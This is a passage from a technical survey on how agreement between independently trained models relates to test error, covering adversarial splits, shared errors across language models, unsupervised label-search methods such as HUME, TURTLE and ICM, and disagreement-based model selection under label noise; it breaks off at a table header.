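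Atanov and colleagues used rival labellings that match the target on about half of the images, which makes the training and test sets similar in size. They compared each adversarial split with a random split of about the same size and class balance, so a smaller training set can't explain a drop in accuracy. Across 24 combinations of a CIFAR-10 class grouping and a discovered task, accuracy on the class groupings dropped sharply, and the networks tended to predict the rival's labels.

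### More classes and larger datasets

The method also works on harder targets. The table gives test accuracy on the original ten classes of CIFAR-10, on whether a face in CelebA (a collection of celebrity photographs) has blond hair, and on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Rival labelling | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | discovered tasks | 0.78 | 0.41 |
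| CelebA, blond hair | untrained network | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, top answer | untrained network | 0.59 | 0.29 |

For CelebA and ImageNet, Atanov and colleagues skipped the computationally intensive search for a rival labelling and used one from an untrained network, since such labellings also have high agreement scores.

Atanov and colleagues divided the ten classes of the target labelling into two groups so that a two-class rival labelling could match it. A ten-class rival could have matched the target without this grouping, but on too few images to leave a useful training set. The training set contains images from the first group that have the rival label 1 and images from the second group that have the rival label 0. The test set contains first-group images with the rival label 0 and second-group images with the rival label 1.

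The correlation is only partial. On CIFAR-10 with five classes in each group, the rival narrows the answer to five classes but doesn't determine which is right. The network still has to learn features that distinguish a cat from a frog, and these may also help it choose the right group. If it always used the rival to choose the group, it would get every test image wrong. If it ignored the rival, its accuracy should be close to the 0.78 of the random split. The observed 0.41 is about halfway between, so the rival caused errors on many images but not all. On CIFAR-10 the result also varied with the choice of groups and rival, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

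### Which labelling the network prefers

To find out what decides the outcome, Atanov and colleagues took ten discovered tasks and four human-labelled ones and built an adversarial split for every pair. They compared accuracy on each target task with the difference between its agreement score and the other task's. Both scores had been measured beforehand on random splits.

Accuracy rose as the target's agreement score increased relative to the rival's. When the two scores differed enough, the networks predicted the labels of the higher-scoring labelling on the test images. The agreement score therefore helps predict which of two labellings a network will follow when both fit the training data, even though it is measured on one labelling at a time.

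Groupings of CIFAR-10's human-labelled classes have agreement scores of about 0.85, while the green-pixel labelling scores 0.98. If networks favour the higher-scoring labelling here too, a network trained on images where the pixel always matches "animal or vehicle" would learn to classify by the pixel. A network may therefore fail to learn a labelling with a high agreement score on a random split if another labelling fits the same training data and scores higher.

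The relationship between agreement and generalisation is empirical, and Atanov and colleagues write that understanding its cause would need theoretical analysis. One plausible explanation is that networks extend easily learned patterns consistently and also prefer them to other patterns, but the experiment doesn't test this.

When the two scores were similar, accuracy was close to 0.5 for both labellings. Atanov and colleagues also measured agreement on the adversarial splits. It stayed high in most cases, which suggests that the runs usually followed a similar mixture of the two labellings, rather than a different mixture each time as if the labels were random.

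The networks had therefore learned a third labelling, different from both the target and the rival. Every test prediction matches one of the two, so this third labelling must match the target on about half of the test images and the rival on the rest, and different runs must mostly divide the images the same way. In the example above, networks might classify by colour when an image is very blue and by shape otherwise.

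Disagreement greatly underestimates error on such a split. If accuracy is 50% and two runs agree on 90% of the test images, the 10% disagreement rate is only a fifth of the 50% error rate. Variance accounts for 5 percentage points of that error and squared bias for the other 45. The runs are also badly calibrated, so the theorem that equates disagreement with test error doesn't apply.

### Wrong answers that language models share

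Adversarial splits are artificial, but separately developed language models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

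Kim and colleagues measured how often two language models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for company and architecture. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

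Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 more recent models on ten benchmarks and found that wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly over the wrong options. They therefore used a stricter baseline for each pair of models, which accounts for how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

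Their measure starts from all cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, and counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share is a product of two parts:

shared error = P(both wrong, given that at least one is) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong)

If the first probability is 0.4 and the second is 0.6, the shared error is 0.24. Tieman and Markou then correct this for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, so that 0 means the models share no more errors than expected from their error rates and the tempting options.

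Most pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicts, and the excess tended to be larger when the two models wrote similarly. Tieman and Markou estimated the similarity of their writing from how well the two models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts compress together, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. The corrected figure averaged 0.167 among the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar fifth.

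The choice of baseline matters more for explaining shared errors than for judging two matching answers without an answer key. Either a tempting option or a similarity between the models can lead them to agree on a wrong answer, and someone who sees only the matching answers is misled in both cases.

Adding more models can help less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. No method that selects one of the models' answers, including a majority vote, can be right on those 17 problems. However, the models may have given different wrong answers, and with so few problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change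 the 5.2% figure considerably.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on Colombian law and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to the shared errors, though a vote also counts the weaker models equally with the best one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to know which without the answer key.

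Agreement can also make classifications look more reliable than they are when the labels are a matter of judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified why students were struggling in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the labels that human raters had settled on.

A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, sampling each question 50 times per run, and concluded that a model's consistency indicates correctness only under some conditions. In a smaller check with three Claude models, confident errors recurred across providers more often than expected by chance.

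### Detecting shared errors through contradictions

Some shared errors can be detected without labels if the questions are logically related. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models to judge pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false statement.

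Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as the share of false statements that both models accept. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, and both accept the false statement in ten pairs. False agreement is then 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true statement. Accepting both statements in a pair is a contradiction, since one of them is false, so false agreement must be at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this lower bound the consistency floor.

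In the other four pairs, at least one of the models rejected the true statement, so its answer was consistent but wrong. If both did so, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. No check on the answers alone can tell these two cases apart, because swapping which statement in the pair is true would turn one into the other without changing any answer. The consistency floor partly avoids this limitation by using the fact that the labels mark exactly one statement in each pair as true.

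The full study covered 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets, four of which had contradiction pairs. Many models tended strongly to answer yes, which easily produces contradictions, so Gorbett and colleagues also reported results with a stricter threshold for counting an answer as yes. With the stricter threshold, the floor detected 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false, and the floor could certify 2% to 11% as false.

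They also tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to judge a statement from a model's internal activations. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. To find out why, Gorbett and colleagues split false agreement into two terms. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

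The first term, the overlap expected from independent errors, fell from 9.3% to 5.4% with probes, while the second term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors, and their errors were about as correlated as before.

Shared errors were also harder to detect with probes on most datasets. The probes had been trained on both statements of each pair, so they gave contradictory answers less often. On one dataset, the floor accounted for only 5% of their false agreement. A low floor can therefore mean either that two models share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent. The guarantee also depends on well-formed pairs. If both statements in a pair are true, accepting both is correct, but the method would count it as an error.

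### Different models and different seeds

An agreement score compares two training runs that differ only in their seed. The runs share their training data, architecture and training recipe, and usually have similar accuracy. Agreement between two different models is a different measure, since they can disagree simply because one is more accurate. If one is right on 95% of questions and the other on 70%, they must disagree on at least 25%.

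The available figures come from tasks and models that differ too much to show whether changing the model reveals more errors than changing the seed. It might, since different models need not share the quirks of one training set. The error and disagreement rates that Zhou and colleagues found for RoBERTa-large imply that a run with a second seed repeats about 83% of the first run's errors on BoolQ, but only about 40% on COPA. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the less accurate of two probes on different models repeated about 60% of the other's errors on false statements.

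Independently trained networks can share a systematic mistake. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine training runs of a 160-million-parameter language model, which differ in seed, data order or initial weights. At a low point during training, they averaged 27.7% accuracy, well below chance, on a test with a repeated name. Replacing the second occurrence of that name shifted all nine runs towards the right answer, which suggests that the mistake had the same cause in each.

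Choosing models from different families is only a weak safeguard against false agreement. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its models came from the same family.

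## Searching for labellings by agreement and by test error

The discovered tasks behind many of the adversarial splits came from an automatic search by Atanov and colleagues, who fixed the network and searched for labellings with a high agreement score. Developers normally choose the labelling first and then look for a network that generalises on it. Later searches have used test error instead of agreement, to try to recover the labels that people would give.

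### Following the gradient of agreement

Labellings with high agreement are too rare to find by trying random ones. Atanov and colleagues therefore used a "task network" to produce the labels. It takes an image and outputs a probability of class 1, so changing its weights changes the labelling. In principle, a large enough task network can produce any labelling of the training images.

Each round of the search has four steps.

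1. The task network labels some images.
2. Two networks with different initial weights train on these labels for 50 steps.
3. The search compares the two networks' predictions on images that are new to them.
4. It calculates how a small change to the task network's weights would have affected the match between the predictions, and adjusts the weights to improve it.

The last step takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to account for the labels' influence on all 50 training steps. It also needs a measure that changes smoothly. The agreement score doesn't change smoothly, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every predicted class the same.

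Atanov and colleagues therefore optimised a proxy. It uses cross-entropy to compare the networks' predicted probabilities instead of their final answers, and the networks train on the task network's probabilities instead of hard labels. Training also uses a simpler optimiser that needs less memory. The proxy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full score after 100 epochs. With these changes, a search on CIFAR-10 took about 24 hours on a single GPU.

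### Keeping the labellings different

A single search finds a single labelling, and restarting it from other weights tended to find similar or identical ones. Atanov and colleagues wanted a varied set, so they maximised

average agreement score − λ × similarity between the labellings

where λ sets how much variety matters. The similarity term also discourages labellings that put every image in one class, because such labellings are all alike. The results were not very sensitive to λ.

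All the labellings share one network, the encoder, because training a separate task network for each would be slow. The encoder maps each image to a point in d-dimensional space. A hyperplane through the origin defines a labelling, with class 1 on one side and class 0 on the other.

For the similarity term, the search uses a penalty that spreads the points evenly over a sphere, so any cut puts about half the images in each class. Two cuts at right angles divide the images into four equal groups. The two labellings match on two of these groups, or half the images, which is the lowest similarity possible.

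In each round, the search picks one of d perpendicular cuts and adjusts the encoder to raise agreement on the labelling that cut produces. Raising agreement on these d cuts was enough to give randomly chosen cuts high agreement too.

### What the search found

With 32 dimensions, the search found 32 labellings of CIFAR-10 that matched each other on 51% of the images on average. Fully trained networks agreed on these labellings about as often as on groupings of the original classes.

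Untrained networks also produce high-agreement labellings without any search, but these are too similar to each other. Atanov and colleagues repeatedly drew untrained networks and kept only labellings that matched each earlier one on less than 55% of the images. This was inefficient, and the resulting labellings had slightly lower agreement scores than the discovered ones.

Some discovered labellings appear to follow colour. In one, the clearest examples of class 1 contain blue sky or water, and those of class 0 are orange. The labellings became harder to interpret as the number of dimensions increased. Atanov and colleagues also found that the pixels that mattered most to each decision were more scattered across the image with 32 dimensions than with eight.

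The results on TinyImageNet are a clearer sign that searching for high agreement doesn't lead to human labels. All the discovered labellings had agreement above 0.8, while groupings of the dataset's own 200 classes had agreement below 0.65. A search that maximised agreement would not select those groupings.

The search also finds different labellings for different architectures. Atanov and colleagues repeated it with the MLP and the vision transformer, and found that a labelling that scored high on one architecture did not always score high on another. Scores were fairly similar between the MLP and the transformer, and ResNet-18 differed from both.

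The correlation between ResNet-18's scores and the MLP's fell from 0.8 to 0.17 once the comparison included labellings discovered for ResNet-18. Part of the drop arises because the search favours labellings on which ResNet-18s agree, regardless of how the MLP scores them. The 0.17 is therefore not an estimate of the correlation across all labellings.

To see whether the search had found any human labellings, Atanov and colleagues looked for the division of the encoder's space that best matched each grouping of the CIFAR-10 classes. For most groupings the best match was poor, although it improved with more dimensions.

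The matches improved noticeably when the encoder received features from SimCLR instead of raw pixels. SimCLR trains a network without labels to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image. The alterations include colour changes, so the features depend less on colour. One resulting labelling grouped vehicles together across varied backgrounds.

The two networks whose agreement guided the search still trained on raw pixels, so it was the change in the encoder's input that made the labellings more human-like. People had chosen SimCLR's alterations, and Atanov and colleagues point out that this choice affects which labellings the search can find. If the alterations included rotation, for example, the search would be less likely to find labellings that depend on the angle of view.

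### Searching by test error

In *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (2023), Gadetsky and Brbić present HUME, a search designed specifically to recover human labels. They observe that a linear classifier can often separate human classes using the features of any good pretrained network. A labelling based on a quirk of one network should be harder to separate using another's features, so HUME looks for labellings that are easy to learn from two sets of features.

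For a labelling τ, their general objective is to minimise

E₁(τ) + E₂(τ)

Here E₁ is the test error of a linear classifier that trains on the first set of features, with τ supplying both the training and test labels, and E₂ is the same for the second set. In practice, HUME considers only labellings that are a linear function of the first set, so a linear classifier can already separate them there. This leaves

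E₂(τ) − η × H(τ)

where H is the entropy of the class sizes, which is highest when all classes are equally large, and η sets its weight. Without the entropy term, HUME puts every image in one class, which is trivially easy to predict.

The first set of features comes from training MoCo, another method that learns without labels, on the dataset itself. The second comes from a large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2. In each round on CIFAR-10, HUME labels 10,000 images, trains a linear classifier on 9,000 of them and measures its error on the other 1,000. It then adjusts the labelling to reduce that error. Gadetsky and Brbić ran 100 such searches and combined the results by majority vote.

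HUME needs the number of classes but not their names. To calculate accuracy, Gadetsky and Brbić paired the classes it found with the human ones in whichever way gave the best match.

On CIFAR-10, the test error of HUME's labellings had a correlation of 0.93 with their distance from the human labels. The correlation was 0.90 on STL-10, a similar dataset, but only 0.47 on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20. These figures cover only labellings that HUME produced, so they don't show that low test error identifies human labels among all possible labellings. The green-pixel labelling, for example, also has low test error, at least for a ResNet-18.

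The table gives accuracy against the human labels. K-means is a standard method that groups points by distance, and SPICE is an earlier method for grouping images without labels.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, MoCo features | 67.7% | 66.9% | 37.5% |
| K-means, MoCo and DINOv2 features | 77.1% | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| SPICE | 86.2% | 84.5% | 46.8% |
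| HUME, MoCo and DINOv2 features | 90.8% | 88.4% | 55.5% |
| Linear classifier trained on human labels, MoCo features | 88.9% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

HUME also reached 51.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ten points above the best earlier method in the comparison. On STL-10, it beat the classifier trained on human labels, but that classifier did not have the DINOv2 features.

Gadetsky and Brbić attribute HUME's advantage to its objective rather than its features, because HUME beat K-means on the same features. The table suggests both matter. On CIFAR-10, adding DINOv2 features improved K-means by 14.5 points, and switching from K-means to HUME added another 7. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 13.8 and 4.2 points. On STL-10, the switch to HUME mattered more, adding 13.7 points compared with 9.4 from the features.

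### Labellings with wide margins

In *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) concluded that this objective favours labellings with a wide margin, meaning that a flat cut can separate the classes while staying far from every image. Suppose four images lie along a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. A cut halfway between 1 and 5 is 2 away from the nearest image, but a cut between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.5 away, so the objective would favour the first cut.

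The argument uses labels of +1 and −1 that a linear classifier can separate. Among all weights w that give every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, let w* be the shortest. The margin is then 1/‖w*‖. Earlier work had shown that after M steps of gradient descent, the classifier's weights are roughly w* × log M, plus terms that stop growing. The exponential loss on an image at the edge of the margin is therefore proportional to exp(−log M), or 1/M. Adding up the losses on these images gives

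loss after M steps ≥ c × ‖w*‖² / M

where c depends on the step size and on a remainder that disappears as M grows. If the loss is small, ‖w*‖ must be small too, so the margin must be wide.

The proof uses the same images for training and testing, so it directly concerns only training loss. Gadetsky and colleagues connect it to test error using known results that a wide margin limits that error. They call the result "rather informal" because it relies on how gradient descent behaves after very many steps.

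They used this result to design a faster method, TURTLE, which searches for labellings with wide margins in several feature spaces at once. It averages the labels produced by a linear function in each space, then adjusts them to reduce the training loss of a linear classifier in every space. Because it uses the same images for training and evaluation, it does not need to calculate a gradient through the training steps. A search on ImageNet took about five minutes, compared with three to five hours for HUME.

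TURTLE still uses test error to choose its final labelling. Gadetsky and colleagues ran it with 50 combinations of settings on each dataset, then measured how well a linear classifier could predict each labelling on held-out images. The correlation between this score and accuracy on human labels averaged 0.61 over 26 datasets. On 20 of them, the labelling with the best score was within 1.5 points of the most accurate one.

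The next table compares the methods when all use CLIP and DINOv2 features. HUME has two versions because either model's features can define the labelling, while the other's are used to measure error.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | Food101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 68.9% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 64.8% |
| HUME, labels from CLIP | 75.3% | 71.2% | 86.5% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
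| HUME, labels from DINOv2 | 69.7% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| TURTLE | 98.0% | 89.1% | 92.8% | 67.8% | 72.4% |

HUME's advantage over K-means is smaller and less consistent here, and one version of HUME does worse than K-means on CIFAR-100 and Birdsnap. TURTLE does best throughout, although it doesn't measure test error during the search. Using both feature spaces to define the labels appears to help a lot.

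Gadetsky and colleagues also compared TURTLE with CLIP's usual "zero-shot" method, which receives the class names and picks the one that best fits each image. Using features from the same CLIP model, TURTLE did better on 13 of the 26 datasets and about equally well on average. With DINOv2 features added, it did better on 15 and was four points more accurate on average. The largest gain was 35 points, on satellite images.

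Good features don't guarantee that TURTLE will find the human labelling. One dataset consists of positive and negative film reviews rendered as images. Linear classifiers trained on human labels reached more than 70% accuracy with CLIP features, so the features contained the distinction. But TURTLE reached only about 54% with features from several versions of CLIP, and about 50% when it also had DINOv2 features. Since the pairing step can swap the two class names, 50% is about the lowest accuracy possible. The search presumably found other labellings with wide margins.

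The number of classes also helps determine which labelling TURTLE finds. On a set of ImageNet images with two human labellings, TURTLE matched the 13 broad classes with 73.1% accuracy and the 260 narrow ones with 85.5%. The number of classes was the only information it received about which labelling to find.

*Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) uses this kind of search to choose which images people should label first when no labels exist yet.

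### Agreement and test error as objectives

Test error seems a more complete objective than agreement because it includes bias as well as variance. But no person provides test labels in these searches, so a search by test error would have to choose them as well as the training labels. Atanov and colleagues preferred agreement partly for this reason.

If the search could choose the test labels freely, choosing training labels for low test error would be nearly the same as choosing them for high agreement. For any training labels, the majority labelling gives the test labels with the lowest error, and with two classes the agreement score limits accuracy on those labels to a fairly narrow range.

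The objectives differ more when some rule connects the test labels to the training labels. In HUME, one linear function of the MoCo features determines both sets of labels, and the classifier must recover that function from the training images. Bias then adds to the test error, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes on every run still has a high error. But this bias is relative to the labels HUME selects, and does not directly measure bias relative to human labels.

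The test error would measure bias relative to human judgement only if people supplied the test labels. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, analyses a search for labels for a large set of images that minimise error on a small human-labelled set. With two classes and n unlabelled images, there are 2ⁿ possible labellings, too many to search exhaustively even on much faster hardware. Makrehchi concludes that people would still have to define the task and label some examples.

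HUME's objective can also be seen as a kind of agreement. For each test image, it compares the prediction of a linear function of MoCo features with that of a classifier trained on DINOv2 or CLIP features. The agreement score compares two networks that differ only in training randomness. Requiring agreement across different feature spaces is stricter, because two ResNet-18s can easily agree on a pattern that only ResNet-18s tend to learn.

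Replacing HUME's test error with the ordinary agreement score would not work well, because linear classifiers fully trained on the same training set end up almost the same whatever their initial weights. They would agree on new images even if the labels were random. An agreement search with linear classifiers would have to vary something other than the initial weights, such as the training images or the features.

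Both objectives can favour labellings unlike human ones, such as the green-pixel labelling, which scores well on both. Gadetsky and Brbić acknowledge that networks can have low test error on labellings no person would choose, and they added the second feature space for this reason. The SimCLR experiment suggests that pretrained features can make labellings more human-like even when agreement is the objective, so HUME may succeed more because of its features than because it uses test error.

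Those features also reflect human choices. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned images. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning without labels, argues more generally that human supervision enters such models through their data and training objectives.

A fair test would run both objectives with the same features and the same set of possible labellings, then compare the results with human labels. The HUME and TURTLE papers, including their appendices, contain no such test, and there doesn't appear to be one in later work. It is therefore unknown whether test error is better than agreement at finding human labels.

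### Label search with language models

More recent searches use a language model, which can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Testing how predictable a set of labels is therefore takes much less computation.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, is close to a search by test error. It looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, by maximising

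α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Each term in the sum treats one example as the test set and the rest as training examples. The second part of the score penalises labels that contradict each other, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that improve the score, and occasionally one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

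Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels ICM found. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, these models were 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. They were 77.0% accurate at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1%. At judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, they were 68.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human annotators' labels.

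ICM has the same problem with trivial labellings as the image searches. Without the penalty for contradictions, it almost always gave every example the same label when comparing replies, but it rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should be unable to solve. They asked for the better of two poems, but defined "better" as mentioning the sun. ICM scored no higher than chance. The rule is simple, but nothing in the task description or the model's concept of a good poem would lead the search to it.

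ICM's mistakes are systematic. When Wen and colleagues replaced its labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the models performed worse. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, some of ICM's errors are a bias that measuring predictability can't detect, because the model predicts the wrong labels as easily as the right ones.

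*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) shares several authors with the work on task discovery, HUME and TURTLE. It searches for the set of answers to many questions that has the highest joint probability under a language model. The model computes the probability of each answer given some of the other questions and their proposed answers, so a set scores well if its answers help predict each other. Giving the same answer to every question can also score well, so the paper adds an entropy term like HUME's to prevent this.

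Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on this objective raised its average accuracy on 13 language tasks from 60.1% to 83.1%, compared with 90.1% after fine-tuning on correct labels. A simpler version adds a model's own earlier answers to its prompt as examples and repeats the process. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.2% to 91.4%, slightly above the 89.9% the model reached with correct examples.

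The gains were smaller on some tasks. When an image model had to count objects in photographs, the search raised accuracy from 25.6% to 42.3%, but fine-tuning on correct labels gave 85.4%. The method works only if correct examples in the prompt would also help the model.

These searches use more human guidance than the original search by agreement. The prompt describes the task and usually names the possible answers, and the model has learned from human text what those words mean. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the pretrained model as a prior that favours some sets of answers over others before the search begins. It therefore calls the search itself unsupervised, but the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised.

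## Agreement compared with validation error for choosing and certifying models

Developers usually choose a model for a given labelling by comparing the candidates' validation error, which is their error on labelled examples kept out of training. When labels are scarce or unreliable, they can instead train two copies of each candidate and compare how often the copies disagree. Measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled inputs.

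### Co-validation

Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, proposed this method for problems with two classes. They assume that every input has one true label and that the two models train on independently drawn training sets of the same size. Let e be the expected error and d the expected disagreement rate, both averaged over training sets as well as inputs. The limits on the error have the same form as those for two runs on one training set:

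(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ e ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2

If the models disagree on 18% of inputs, their error must be between 10% and 90%. The upper limit is never below 50%, so only the lower limit is of much use.

A learner that always predicts the same class never disagrees with itself, whatever its error. Madani and colleagues therefore estimated error as the larger of the training error and the lower limit. This reveals the error of a constant learner, but not that of a learner that memorises its training examples and predicts one class for every other input.

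They tested the estimate with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on text documents and several other datasets. Cross-validation was slightly better at choosing between models when training examples were drawn at random. Disagreement was better under active learning, where the learner requests labels for the examples it is least sure about. Those examples are unusually hard, so cross-validation on them overestimates the models' error, whereas disagreement can be measured on ordinary inputs. In 26 active-learning experiments, choosing by disagreement gave a better model than two-fold cross-validation 16 times, a worse one five times and a tie five times.

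### Errors that no model can avoid

The assumption of one true label per input fails when labels are noisy. Even the best possible classifier then has a nonzero error rate, called the Bayes error. A classifier's excess risk is its error rate minus the Bayes error.

Nikolaou illustrates this with a synthetic problem. Each input belongs to one of eight equally common groups and has 16 random binary features unrelated to its class. The correct class is 1 for four of the groups and 0 for the other four. Random noise flips 20% of the labels in half of the groups and 10% in the rest. A classifier that predicts the correct class for every group still has an error of 15%, the Bayes error.

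To measure how much a learner's predictions vary, Nikolaou uses "expressed information", V, which is the entropy of the prediction for an input over fresh training samples and seeds. The name refers to how far the particular training sample, including its wrong labels, affects predictions on new inputs. With two classes, if a share π of the runs departs from the most common prediction,

V = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

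disagreement = 2π(1 − π)

V and the disagreement are both zero when all runs agree and highest when the runs split evenly, so they rank inputs in the same order. For π = 0.1, V is 0.47 bits and the disagreement is 0.18.

Suppose again that 80% of identical-looking inputs have the label 1, so the lowest possible error is 20%. If only 90% of the runs predict class 1, the expected error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the excess risk is 0.06. In general, if η is the probability of label 1 and the most common prediction is the best one,

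excess risk = |2η − 1| × π

which here gives 0.6 × 0.1. If every run predicted class 1, both the disagreement and the excess risk would be zero, but the error would still be 20%.

Disagreement therefore tracks excess risk rather than total error, as long as the most common prediction is the best one. When it isn't, which Nikolaou calls "modal bias", π in the formula becomes 1 − π, and low disagreement means high excess risk.

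### When disagreement still equals total error

According to the GDE, disagreement equals total error, which seems to conflict with this result. Nikolaou shows that, under label noise, the GDE holds for some learners but not others.

With enough data, disagreement equals error for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of a training example almost identical to the test input. In the 80% example, the copied label and the test label are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.8. They differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is the rule's error. Two copies of the rule with separate training samples also predict two such independent labels, so they disagree with the same probability.

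Other learners fit every noisy label, but the noise doesn't affect their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou constructs an extreme case, "memorise-and-smooth", which returns the memorised label for a training input and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training examples in the same group. With enough data, the vote almost always gives the best answer. Disagreement then falls to zero while the error stays at the Bayes error, so the GDE is off by exactly that amount.

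The table gives results on the synthetic problem with 4,096 training examples and ten copies of each learner. (The nearest-neighbour figures differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from a separate run.)

| Learner | Test error | Excess risk | Disagreement, separate samples | Disagreement, seeds only | V (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.150 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
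| Vote of about 64 nearest neighbours | 0.150 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.360 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.273 | 0.124 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.593 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.280 | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.103 | 0.613 |

All of these learners except the vote of 64 neighbours fit nearly every training label, so training error can't rank them. Disagreement between copies trained on separate samples ranks all six correctly by excess risk. This disagreement is close to the total error for the last two learners, but for the random forest it is only 1.4%, while the error is 15.4%.

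Nikolaou also trained a small neural network on this problem until it fitted its training labels. As the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, the network's excess risk rose from 5.1 to 7.5 percentage points, and V rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits. Across 120 combinations of learner, noise level and training-set size, V and excess risk had a rank correlation of 0.96.

### Choosing between flexible models

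If disagreement tracks excess risk, we can choose between models by picking the one whose copies disagree least. Nikolaou's rule is to pick the model with the lowest V, estimated on unlabelled inputs. With only two copies of each model, the estimate for each input is zero if they agree and a fixed positive number if they disagree, so the rule amounts to picking the model with the lowest disagreement rate.

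Nikolaou compared this rule with validation on 15 datasets of at most 2,000 examples each. The test labels were correct, but the training and validation labels contained one of three kinds of noise. Symmetric noise changed 20% of labels at random, class-dependent noise changed labels in some classes more often or in a particular direction, and instance-dependent noise mostly affected examples near the boundary between classes. Five seeds for each combination of dataset and noise gave 225 cases. The six candidates were all flexible enough to fit noisy labels: the nearest-neighbour rule, a full-depth decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting, a support vector machine and a small neural network.

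The measure of success is regret, the test error of the chosen candidate minus that of the best candidate. Choosing a model with 12% error when the best has 10% gives a regret of two percentage points. The table gives regret in percentage points and computing time relative to ordinary holdout validation, which trains on 80% of the data and validates on the rest.

| Selection method | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent noise | Instance-dependent noise | All cases | Cost |
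|---|---|---|---|---|---|
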